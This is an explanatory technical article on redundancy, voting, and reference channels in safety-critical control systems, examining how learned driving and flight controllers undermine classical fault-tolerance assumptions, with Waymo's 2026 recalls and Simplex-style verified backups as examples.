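# Redundancy and fault tolerance for control systems built on learned models, where no reference channel exists

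## How redundant control systems detect and survive faults

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working after something inside it goes wrong. Engineers mostly achieve it through redundancy. They install more sensors, computers and actuators than the task requires, compare their outputs, and have a spare take over when one fails. Airliners with electrical flight controls, nuclear reactors and, increasingly, self-driving cars depend on redundancy. These methods were developed when engineers wrote every rule a control computer followed and could work out what its output should be. Many controllers now contain models that learn their behaviour from data, and for much of what these models do, nobody can specify the correct output in advance. How far redundancy can still protect such systems depends on how it works in older ones.

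### The loop and its channels

A control loop repeats three steps, often many times a second. Sensors measure the state of a machine, a computer calculates a response, and actuators carry it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle starts again. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006), a paper by Airbus engineers, describes such a loop in an airliner. The pilot moves a side-stick, and the flight control computers interpret the movement and drive the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Instruments for air data, acceleration and rotation feed the aircraft's response back to the computers. The control loop of a self-driving car has the same structure. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019), a joint study by BMW and RWTH Aachen University, divides it into blocks. Environment perception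 merges camera, radar and ultrasonic data into a model of the traffic situation, trajectory planning computes a path through it, and actuator management turns the path into commands for the powertrain and brakes.

A channel is a complete path from sensors to a control command that can run the control loop or check another channel. In a learned channel, a model trained on data, usually a neural network, makes the main decisions. Developers adjust the model's numerical parameters on a large body of examples until its outputs fit, instead of writing the rules that turn camera images into a list of pedestrians and vehicles, or that list into a driving path. The model then replaces the hand-written program, while the sensors, actuators and repeating loop stay the same. Aviation has begun to move the same way. In *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Airbus engineer Traverse (2026) names finding the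 airport, and then the runway, as a task for AI in flight.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three words that people mix up in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Redundancy acts after an error occurs and before it causes a failure. Many errors never reach the output, and a fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

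The upset of a JetBlue Airbus A320 on 30 October 2025 illustrates this chain. The aircraft suddenly pitched and lost 100 feet of altitude. US investigators counted 22 injured occupants, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. Airbus later said that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, as Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320* reported. If radiation caused the upset, it was the fault, the corrupted data was the error, and the unwanted movement was the failure. The remedy for about two thirds of the affected aircraft was to return to an earlier version of the software, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. This suggests that a weakness inside the computer also played a part. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "vulnerability" for an internal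 fault that lets an external one do harm.

In a silent failure, a channel stops producing output, while in an erratic failure it produces wrong output. Silent failures are easy to detect with a timer or a heartbeat, which is a short message that a computer sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. Schorn's TU Wien thesis, *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* (2021), surveys several such schemes. A heartbeat is little use against an erratic failure, because the faulty computer may keep sending heartbeats along with plausible but wrong commands. Much of redundancy engineering therefore involves turning erratic failures into silent ones. Engineers call a channel fail-silent if it cuts its own output whenever it detects an error. Its error detection can miss a failure and let it through, or raise a false alarm and reject a correct output.

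Whether a control system can simply go silent after a fault depends on the machine. A fail-safe system may stop because stopping does little harm. The electrical controls of the Airbus A310 moved only the slats, flaps and spoilers. Traverse and colleagues explain that the aircraft could tolerate losing them, though the crew would have more work, but that a surface moving without a command could be catastrophic. On the A320 the computers control all the surfaces and must be available under all circumstances, so the system has to be fail-operational. *Comparison of fail-operational software architectures from the viewpoint of an automotive application* (2016) defines a fail-operational system as one that maintains certain functions for a certain time despite certain faults. For a car that time can be short, and Ghadhab and colleagues give 10 seconds as an example. Schorn points out that a car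 reaches a safe state more easily and quickly than an aircraft, so it needs to tolerate only single faults.

### Four designs

The simplest design runs two identical channels side by side. Both read the sensors and compute a command, and in every cycle a comparator checks the difference between the two commands. If the difference is below a threshold, the command goes to the actuators; if not, the comparator cuts the output. The pair detects any fault that makes the commands differ by more than the threshold, including an erratic failure that would look normal in one channel alone. It cannot keep operating after such a fault, because a difference between 2 degrees and 9 degrees of elevator does not show which command is wrong. The design therefore assumes that stopping is acceptable. It also assumes that no fault puts the same wrong command into both channels. Avižienis and colleagues accept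 identical channels as a defence against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. A design fault, however, is present in both copies, so an input that triggers it makes both compute the same wrong answer.

The threshold is hard to set because two healthy channels rarely agree exactly. They sample their sensors at slightly different moments, and the sensors themselves differ a little. The threshold must be wide enough to avoid false alarms from these differences but narrow enough to catch real faults. In an account of the Space Shuttle's avionics, NASA recalls that the initial plan was simply to compare redundant data, discard whatever diverged too far and select the middle value, but managing the redundancy proved "extremely complex and troublesome". Airbus had the same problem, since monitoring that raises too many warnings becomes a burden to airlines.

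A system with three channels can keep working when one fails. In each cycle, a simple component called a voter compares the three channels' commands and picks an output. Since the numbers seldom match exactly, an inexact voter accepts values that lie close together or passes on the middle one, such as 2.1 from 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees. If one channel goes silent or becomes erratic, the system continues without interruption, and because the other two agree, it can also identify the faulty channel and shut it down. With only two channels left, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which channel is wrong. Each primary flight computer on the Boeing 777 contains three "lanes" that make the same calculation on different microprocessors with separate power supplies, according to FlightGlobal. When one lane fails, it shuts down and the other two carry on. When a second fails, the whole computer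 shuts down, because the remaining lane has nothing to check it.

Avižienis and colleagues also warn that a system that silently outvotes a bad channel conceals a loss of redundancy that may eventually be fatal, so practical designs detect and flag the loss as well. Voting also depends on a sound voter, since every command passes through it. In their three-path version of a self-driving car, Ghadhab and colleagues require only ASIL B, a middle grade on the car industry's scale of safety integrity, for each path, but ASIL D, the highest, for the voter. Finally, voting assumes that two channels do not go wrong together in the same way, because the vote would then remove the healthy one.

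Requiring two working channels out of three, rather than just one, lets a control system use a majority to identify a faulty channel. In *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022) computed the survival probability of many combinations of sensors and processors. They rejected the arrangements that survived longest, in which any single working unit suffices, because without a majority such a system needs extra equipment to find out which units are still working properly.

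A command and monitor pair also consists of two channels, but gives them different jobs. The command channel computes commands and sends them to the actuator. The monitoring channel checks those commands with its own software and disconnects the command channel when the results diverge significantly. Like two identical channels, the pair detects hardware faults, but it also catches many software faults because its channels run different programs. By itself, the pair cannot keep operating after it detects a fault, because the monitor has disconnected the command channel. The design assumes that no single mistake, such as an error in a shared requirement, causes the same error in both programs. It also assumes that the monitor works. A faulty monitor may disconnect a good command channel, which reduces availability, or its fault may stay hidden until the command channel also fails, which reduces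 safety. In automated driving, engineers often call the command channel the doer, the monitor the checker, and the path that takes over the fallback.

In one standby arrangement that Schorn describes, two channels each check themselves for faults and stop sending output when they find one. One channel drives the actuators until it fails, and the system then disconnects it and activates the other. A hot standby runs all the time, so it can take over almost at once, but it wears out and uses energy while it waits. A cold standby avoids that wear and energy use but has to start up before it can take over. As a compromise, the active channel can regularly copy its state and input data to the standby, which shortens the switch.

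A system with a standby survives the loss of its active channel only if something else detects the loss. The proportion of faults that a detection method catches is its coverage, and even small gaps in coverage matter. Suppose that the active channel fails in 1 mission out of 1,000 and that its diagnostics catch 99 per cent of those failures. The missed failures would spoil 1 mission in 100,000. That is ten times the rate at which an equally reliable hot standby would fail by chance in the same mission as the active channel, which is 1 in a million. The design also assumes that the standby is healthy when it takes over, but a cold standby may have had a dormant fault for months. After the switch, the system has no spare left, so Schorn treats the second channel as a means of reaching a safe state. A car would use it for a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.

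### How an Airbus combines them

Aviation rules require that no single failure in the flight controls cause a catastrophe, and that any catastrophic combination of failures have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Traverse and colleagues explain how the Airbus A340-600 meets both requirements for pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose.

Each flight control computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, with separate processors, memory, power supplies and software. When the channels' results diverge, relays disconnect the computer from the outside, and the monitoring channel also switches the actuator to standby. Four of these computers can control pitch, though only one is needed. Normally PRIM1, a primary computer, moves the elevators. If PRIM1 or one of its actuators fails, PRIM2 takes over, using different actuators on different hydraulic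 circuits. If necessary, control then passes to SEC1, a secondary computer, and finally to another secondary computer. The waiting computers are kept powered up so that dormant faults can be detected, and each is always active on another part of the flight controls. Three computers would satisfy the safety objectives, but the fourth allows an airline to take off with one already broken.

The primary and secondary computers are deliberately different. On the A380, they use different processors and different tools to generate their code. The secondary computer has fewer functions. It lacks, for example, the protections that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle. The engineers consider it more robust because it is simpler.

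Two incidents tested this choice. On one A320 flight the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both elevator and aileron computers, the A320's equivalent of the primary computers, shut down. A batch of these computers contained a component whose temperature range did not match its specification. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure in a single component temporarily trapped the logic of all three primary computers until a reset cleared it. Both were common-cause failures, in which several channels fail because of one shared cause. The manufacturer, which has an interest in showing that its architecture works, reports that identical computers failed together in service and that the unlike computers were the remaining protection.

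As the number of component suppliers shrinks, two design teams that choose their parts independently become more likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore stopped relying on independent choices and had the two teams agree to use different components.

### How much a vote gains, and what a shared cause takes away

The value of a two-out-of-three vote follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that one channel fails during some period, such as an hour or a mission, and suppose that the three channels fail independently. The vote is lost if two channels fail or if all three do. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), since there are three ways to pick the pair and the remaining channel must work. All three fail with probability p³. The sum is

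3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001, this comes to 0.000002998, or about 3 in a million, so a single channel fails more than 300 times as often as the three-channel system. The formula is slightly pessimistic because it counts every double failure as a loss, even when the two bad channels disagree and the system could at least shut down.

Two-out-of-three voting improves reliability only while each channel's failure probability p is below one half. Above that, the voting system's failure probability, 3p² − 2p³, is higher than a single channel's. Channels can reach that threshold if nobody repairs them. A processor that fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 hours, as Julitz and colleagues assume, is more likely than not to have failed after about 6,900 hours. Their system with two-out-of-three voting on both sensors and processors becomes less reliable than the unduplicated one during its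 service life. Aircraft stay far below the threshold because maintenance staff replace failed computers.

Now let a small part of the failures be shared. Reliability engineers often write this part as a fraction β of each channel's failures, the ones that strike all three channels at once. The voter has no defence against them. The total failure probability is then approximately

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² − 2[(1 − β)p]³.

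With β = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the shared term is 0.00005 and the independent terms add 0.0000027. The total is about 5 in 100,000, nearly 18 times the figure for independent channels, and the shared cause accounts for 95 per cent of it. The value of β is illustrative, not measured, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact size. Because the shared term grows with p and the independent one with p², the shared term makes up more of the total as channels become more reliable. Adding a fourth or fifth channel does not reduce βp, so voting can make the failure probability at most 1/β times lower than that of a single channel, here 20 times.

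To meet the aviation target of less than one failure in a billion hours, three independent channels would each need a failure probability of about 1.8 in 100,000 per hour. If the channels share 5 per cent of their failures, each needs a probability of about 2 in 100 million per hour, roughly 900 times lower.

Designers therefore try to reduce β instead of adding copies. They separate the channels physically, power them from different sources and build them differently. Julitz and colleagues find that a system on a single control unit is more reliable when only independent failures are counted, but that several communicating units resist shared causes better because they allow more varied parts. For software, Avižienis and colleagues recommend separate designs and implementations of the same function, although experiments have found that independently written programs can still fail on the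 same inputs.

### What a reference channel adds

Comparing two channels shows whether they disagree, but it shows which one is wrong only if one of them is a reference channel. Engineers trust a reference to be right, usually because it is simple enough to verify, so they attribute any significant disagreement to the other channel. With a reference, two channels are enough to detect an erratic failure, locate it and keep operating, which otherwise takes three.

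Ghadhab and colleagues give a worked example for a car. A nominal path computes the full trajectory, including comfort functions, and has no special safety requirements. A safety path runs beside it as a hot standby, with reduced perception and planning, and meets ASIL D. A checking block tests whether the nominal trajectory lies within the safe range computed by the safety path. If so, the car follows the nominal trajectory. Otherwise, it follows the safety path's trajectory and continues in a degraded mode. Ghadhab and colleagues present the design as an illustration and do not claim that BMW builds its cars this way. The Simplex design follows the same reasoning, with a simple, verified controller backing up a complex one.

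The study also contains a design without this check. In that design, the main path detects its own hardware failures and signals them to a switch, which activates a cold fallback. Nothing judges the trajectory itself, so a dangerous trajectory from a sound processor does not trigger the switch.

A reference can be useful without covering everything. The A340-600 normally has three units that measure air data and motion. When only one is left, the computers check its readings partly against independent sources, mainly an accelerometer, and the system replaces its active protections with warnings to the crew. The accelerometer cannot replace the whole unit, but it can expose some of its errors. A reference can also be wrong. If its safe range is too narrow, it rejects good trajectories, and if the range is too wide, it accepts bad ones. But engineers can examine a simple channel closely enough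 to know how often it will make each error.

A control system with no reference channel uses the majority of its channels as a substitute, on the assumption that most of them are right. Classical designs satisfy this assumption, and the others they depend on, under three conditions.

Detecting a fault by comparison requires a correct output to compare with. For a given stick position and airspeed, a control law yields one elevator angle, within a small tolerance, so a large difference means that something is wrong. Traverse's 2026 slides cover AI as an adviser, as a virtual co-pilot and as a rescuer that devises a way out of an emergency, and the notes on these roles include the entry "Vote?". Three channels can vote on an angle, but three plans for diverting to another airport may all be sound and have no middle value.

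Redundant channels have to fail separately. Identical computers may not do so if they share a component or a cooling system, as those on the A320 and A340 did. Learned channels may also share training data, or handle the same kind of scene poorly. They can then produce the same wrong output while every part works as designed. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency.

The standby must also be able to take over, which means starting in time and handling the situation that made the active channel fail. On the A340-600, a single computer of either type can control the aircraft. A car that loses its main channel at motorway speed needs a standby that can perceive the road well enough to stop on it safely.

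## How learned controllers fail, and why their outputs are hard to compare

A worn bearing or an overheated processor fails because it has changed physically since it last passed inspection, but a learned channel can fail without changing. Its parameters are the same as the day before and its processor runs correctly, but its output is wrong because training did not prepare it for the scene in front of its cameras. The same channel may work perfectly a minute later in a different scene. The processor can also break, but the classical designs already deal with that.

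### Failures with nothing broken

A learned failure is more like a coding bug than a worn part, because a particular input triggers it in every copy of the program. But a programmer can trace a bug to the faulty line and the requirement it violates, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of parameters acting together, none of which is wrong on its own. Developers usually correct a learned failure by adding examples and retraining, which may also change how the network responds to scenes it previously handled well.

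A learned controller often has no precise specification to judge its outputs against. For example, a car should stay out of water deep enough to carry it away, but nobody can write down which camera images show such water. The examples and labels in the training data serve as the specification instead, and they cover only the cases that somebody thought to collect.

The wrong output also tends to look normal. Many networks that sort images into categories end by turning raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a network has three categories, "open lane", "closed lane" and "stationary vehicle", and gives a strange scene the scores 8, 2 and 1. The usual formula raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which puts "open lane" at 99.7 per cent. That figure measures how much better "open lane" fits than the other two categories, not whether any of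 them fits. A check that rejects only low-confidence outputs would accept this one.

### The Waymo recalls of 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its cars over several failures of this type in 2026. US manufacturers must report any safety defect they find to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which publishes the reports. Waymo's driving software relies heavily on learned models, but the company did not say in these reports whether a learned model or a hand-written rule made the wrong choice.

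Waymo described the first case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April, an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be impassable, slowed the car and drove on. Floodwater near San Antonio swept the car away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, which dates the event a day later. A second copy of the software using the same sensors would have chosen the same reduced speed, so a comparator would have found no difference between the two commands and passed them on.

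Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the software defect, whereas a badly made part is often present in only a fraction of the vehicles recalled for it. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, but this did not change how the software responds to water. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall. In early May, the opposite error apparently occurred in Austin. FOX 7 Austin reports that a Waymo blocked traffic where water covered the road, while witnesses saw human drivers in the next lane get through easily.

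In the second case, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The software had not recognised the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

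Those seven cars were in effect an accidental test of identical copies. Each ran the same driving system with its own view of the road, and all made the same mistake. A second copy inside any one car would have been even less likely to respond differently, because it would have shared that car's view. A second copy might still have disagreed in some cases, but nobody can calculate how often, because Waymo does not report how many of its cars handled the same roadworks correctly.

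By 29 June, all 3,871 recalled vehicles had new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice that lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three more cars entered coned-off lanes. California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

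The November recall covers 4,488 of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The flood recall also covered both generations, so pairing an old generation with a new one from the same developer might not have prevented either failure. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and it stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

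Waymo filed a recall over manual traffic control on the same day. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A second copy of the controller using the same cameras would have lost sight of the officer at the same moment.

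Software updates can also introduce a failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. It covers software releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November 2025. On 22 September, one car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Unlike parts, which wear out one at a time and at different ages, a release can give the whole fleet a new weakness within days. The correction spreads just as quickly, but it may not work. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the November release solved the problem, because most of the violations came after it.

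### Why a failure rate per hour describes them badly

Reliability calculations usually give each component a constant failure rate, as Julitz and colleagues did for processors. This works for electronics in the middle of their life, when failures come from many small, unrelated physical causes and one hour of operation is much like another.

The failure rate of a learned channel depends on what it meets. Divide the world into types of scene. Let r be how often per hour the car meets a given type, and q the probability that the channel mishandles it. The failure rate is then the sum over all types:

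r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + r₃q₃ + …

Suppose the channel mishandles half of all closed freeway lanes. If it encounters one every 10,000 hours, closed lanes cause one failure every 20,000 hours. If it operates at night in a city that is repairing its freeways, and encounters one every two hours, they cause one failure every four hours. The same software then fails on closed lanes 5,000 times as often. Waymo's interim remedy for flooding relied on the same relationship, since it reduced how often the vehicles encountered flooding without changing how likely they were to mishandle it.

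An average over a whole fleet hides these differences. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it provides over half a million trips a week, so the 13 construction-zone events that it dated between 11 April and 18 May come to about one in 200,000 trips. But all 13 happened on three days. If they had occurred independently and at a constant rate over those 38 days, the probability of seven on any given day would have been about 8 in 100 million. This calculation is rough, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period and mentions other events without listing them. Still, the clustering is far too strong to be chance, and the obvious cause is roadworks that many cars met on the same day.

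Clustering also weakens the case for voting. Three identical learned channels with the same inputs fail together in this way, so for these failures β, the fraction of each channel's failures that is shared, is 1. A two-out-of-three vote then fails as often as a single channel. Small differences between the channels' inputs would bring β slightly below 1. Differently trained models might lower it further, but the size of the reduction would have to be measured.

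### When several answers are right

Identical copies of a learned controller can all give the same wrong output, so a designer might prefer channels that differ. But those channels may disagree even when all of them are right.

A car 2 metres wide is approaching an obstacle, also 2 metres wide, in the middle of an otherwise empty road. The car passes safely only if its centre is more than 2 metres to one side of the obstacle's centre. Channel A plans to pass 2.5 metres to the left and channel B 2.5 metres to the right, so each plan leaves half a metre of clearance. The average of the two offsets is zero, which takes the car straight into the obstacle.

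A comparator also fails here, because no threshold can work when two safe plans differ more from each other than one of them differs from a fatal plan. The two plans are 5 metres apart, so any sensible threshold would treat the difference as a fault and cut off two good channels. Widening the threshold to 5 metres would remove this false alarm, but it would also accept a plan that hits the obstacle, since channel A's safe plan is only 2.5 metres from a head-on collision.

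A set is convex if every point on a straight line between any two of its members also belongs to it. The acceptable elevator angles for a given stick position form a short interval, which is convex, so the average of two good angles is also good. The safe positions beside an obstacle form two separate intervals, one on each side, so averaging a position from each can cause a collision.

Many aircraft voters take the middle value instead of the average. This is safer for a single number, because the middle of three values is always one that a channel proposed. But a plan contains several numbers, and taking the middle of each one separately can produce a plan that no channel proposed. Suppose that, to avoid an obstacle ahead, A steers left at 50 km/h, B steers right at 50 km/h, and C stays in the lane and brakes to a stop. The middle steering value is C's, straight ahead, and the middle speed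 is 50 km/h, so the vehicle hits the obstacle even though all three plans were safe.

A voter can avoid this by choosing one complete plan. It needs a basis for choosing, and counting votes does not help when every plan has one vote. It also has to keep to its choice, because if it picks left in one cycle and right in the next, the car may follow a path down the middle. Similar problems arise whenever a car can merge ahead of a lorry or behind it, or can cross a junction now or wait.

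### Correct programs that disagree near a threshold

Channels can disagree even when the specification permits only one answer. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson described this problem in 1989 in *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software*. In N-version software, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the results.

Suppose the specification requires a car to brake when it is less than 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. One program calculates a gap of 1.99 seconds and brakes. Another reads its radar a few milliseconds later, calculates 2.01 seconds and does not. Both programs are correct, but the 2-second threshold turns a 1 per cent difference between their gaps into the difference between braking and carrying on, which is too large for a tolerance on the commands to absorb. With three programs, the voter would reject the output of a healthy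 one and might shut it down.

Rounding the gap before the comparison only moves the boundary where the programs disagree. Rounded to one decimal place, for example, 1.949 becomes 1.9 and 1.951 becomes 2.0. No rounding rule avoids this problem. A rule that always gave the same result for two numbers differing by a hundredth or less would have to treat 1.00 like 1.01, 1.01 like 1.02, and so on, until every number had the same result and the comparison gave no information.

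Engineers can avoid this by making the programs exchange their values for the gap and agree on one before any of them decides. Every program must then calculate a gap at the same point in its work, which reduces the diversity that justified having several programs.

Even this remedy may be impossible with learned channels, because a network that turns camera images directly into a driving path need not contain any number that represents the gap. The network still has boundaries where a small change in the image produces a different manoeuvre, but they result from training, and its developers do not know where most of them are. If a network scores "pass left" at 0.51 and "pass right" at 0.49, a slightly different image can reverse the order. Two identical copies whose cameras take pictures a few milliseconds apart may then choose opposite sides of the obstacle. Comparing identical copies can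 therefore raise an alarm when both plans are safe and fail to raise one when both copies drive into a flooded road.

### Why a channel that is not in control drifts

While one channel is in control, the sensors measure the results of its commands, so each waiting channel receives data from situations that its own commands might never have produced.

Suppose the active channel stays behind a slow lorry that the waiting channel would have overtaken ten seconds earlier. The waiting channel now receives images of the lorry's rear doors and recommends pulling out, and it may keep doing so for a minute. A monitor that counts disagreements would record hundreds, although they all come from one early difference in the channels' choices and neither channel has made an error. The waiting channel may also be in a situation that its training data barely cover, because drivers who overtake early rarely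 follow a lorry for long. Its recommendations may then be worse than if it had been driving all along.

Drift can hide errors as well as create disagreements. Suppose the waiting channel steers half a degree too far to the left. At 30 metres per second, that error would move the car sideways by about 26 centimetres per second, or 1.3 metres in five seconds if nothing corrected it. But the active channel keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the waiting channel starts each cycle from a good position and the two commands never differ by more than half a degree. That difference may fall within a tolerance wide enough for ordinary sensor differences. The car would start to move sideways only after the waiting channel took over.

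Ordinary controllers drift too, because many of them add up the remaining error over time and correct for the total. In the active channel, the aircraft responds to the commands, so the error falls to zero and the total settles. A waiting channel's commands move nothing, so if its sensor reads 0.1 degrees too high, the error remains and the total reaches 60 degree-seconds after ten minutes. Engineers can prevent this by regularly copying the active channel's total into the waiting one. Two copies of the same network can exchange their internal state in the same way, though this also passes on any error in it. This generally doesn't work between different networks, because a number that represents a lorry's speed in one has no known counterpart in the other.

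The table below lists what the classical designs assume and what happens to each assumption when the channels are learned.

| Classical assumption | With learned channels |
|---|---|
| Each situation has one correct output, within a small tolerance | Several outputs may be correct and far apart, and a blend of them may be unsafe |
| A large difference between channels means that one is faulty | The difference may come from two good plans, a close decision or drift |
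| Channels fail separately | Identical copies share every learned weakness, and differently trained ones may share some |
| Each channel has a constant failure rate | The rate depends on the scenes it meets and can change with every software release |
| A faulty channel stays faulty until someone repairs it, so the system should shut it down | The channel may work well in the next scene, and shutting it down may remove a good channel |
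| Self-tests and heartbeats reveal much of what goes wrong | The hardware passes its tests and the wrong output looks normal |
| A specification defines correct behaviour | Training examples stand in for much of it, and they leave gaps |
| A waiting channel follows the situation as the active one does | It receives situations that its own choices would not have produced |

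## The case for a simple verified backup

Engineers can keep many of the assumptions in this table if one channel stays simple enough to verify. The learned channel still drives or flies the machine, and the simple one takes over when the machine nears a state it could not recover from.

Proponents of a simple verified backup argue that nobody can establish in advance where a neural network will fail. They do not claim that hand-written controllers perform better. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) treats AI components as untrustworthy by definition and concentrates on containing them. Proving the network itself correct is not yet an alternative, because the available methods need a lot of computation and do not scale to the large networks in modern driving systems (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026, *Synergistic Simplex*).

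The arrangement also avoids the problem of several right answers, because it checks only whether the car could still stop in time after the plan's next command. Plans to steer around an obstacle on the left and on the right may both pass that test. Drift also matters less, because nothing compares the backup's commands with those of the channel in control.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, extend the argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers now build into robots and vehicles. They would run such a model under a monitor, with a verified controller ready to intervene, rather than make it the trusted core of a machine. The paper is a research agenda, not an experiment, but it shows that this position still has support now that models are much more capable.

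### The states from which a backup can recover

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known version, Simplex, in 2001. Engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines. Its three parts correspond to the doer, the fallback and the checker. An advanced controller runs the machine most of the time but has no proof of safety. A safe controller performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe when it starts from certain states. In every cycle, a decision rule chooses which controller commands the actuators.

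The proof covers only certain starting states because every controller has limits. For example, the safe controller for a pole balanced upright on a motorised arm may recover from a tilt of 10 degrees if the pole is barely moving, but not if it is already falling fast. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it always brings the machine back to its target. For safety, the machine must also stay within its limits on the way back. The decision rule has to switch to the safe controller while the machine is still inside this region, since a later switch may come too late.

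Engineers can calculate such a region in several ways. One uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and always decreases while the safe controller is running. If every state where the function is below some value is safe, a machine that starts below that value stays below it and remains safe. This method finds only part of the true region, so the monitor switches earlier than it has to. Reachability analysis computes all the states that could follow from the present one. It misses less of the region but can take too long to run in every cycle.

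Nesti and colleagues used the energy method for a balancing pendulum. For a small wheeled rover, whose surroundings are harder to describe with equations, they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. They also separated the two controllers on one chip with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, while sensing, actuation, the monitor and the safe controller run in the other. This separation protects the second machine from attacks on the network's large body of supporting software. It also lets the monitor switch to the safe controller when the network misses a deadline. It does not protect against a failure of the chip, which both machines share.

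Switching back to the learned controller also needs a rule. Repeatedly switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable, even if either controller would keep it stable alone. Designers therefore often return control only when the machine is well inside the safe region.

### A switching rule for a car

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe controller can simply brake. Let v be the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The car needs a distance of

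vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that is 10 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres of braking. The monitor must switch no later than about 43 metres from the obstacle.

In practice the monitor must switch slightly earlier. If it checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the threshold has to be at least 45.3 metres. Friction matters much more, because on a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the car needs 76.7 metres. A monitor that cannot measure friction has to assume the wet figure, so on a dry road it would brake more than 33 metres too soon. Most of the effort in later versions of Simplex has gone into reducing such unnecessary interventions.

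Aviation calls this kind of protection runtime assurance, and its best-known example guards against pilot error. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16 fighters in 2014, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up. If a stored terrain map shows that this path would come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Engineers can analyse this one manoeuvre thoroughly, whereas they cannot verify a pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would be tempted to turn it off if it kept interrupting them.

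Some airliners use a more general form of the design, in which simple monitors check a complex subsystem and start a higher-level recovery when they detect a problem (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*).

### Checking plans, and choosing among backups

The original design requires engineers to analyse the safe controller beforehand. A black-box version does the check during operation. In each cycle, the monitor takes the advanced controller's next command, adds a sequence of backup commands and calculates whether the whole sequence ends safely. If it does, the machine executes the first command and stores the rest. If it does not, or if the calculation takes too long, the machine follows the sequence stored in the previous cycle.

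Suppose the car in the example is 46 metres from the obstacle and moves 2 metres per cycle. The next command would take it to 44 metres, from which it can still stop, so the monitor approves the command and stores the braking sequence. The command after that would take it to 42 metres, which is too close, so the car brakes from 44 metres. Neither controller needs its own proof, but the calculation has to be right and finish in time often enough to be useful.

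Neural Simplex, a 2020 version of Simplex, lets the safe controller send limited information to the learned one so that the safe controller has to step in less often. While the safe controller is in charge, the system retrains the learned controller on its unsafe choices and can later return control to it.

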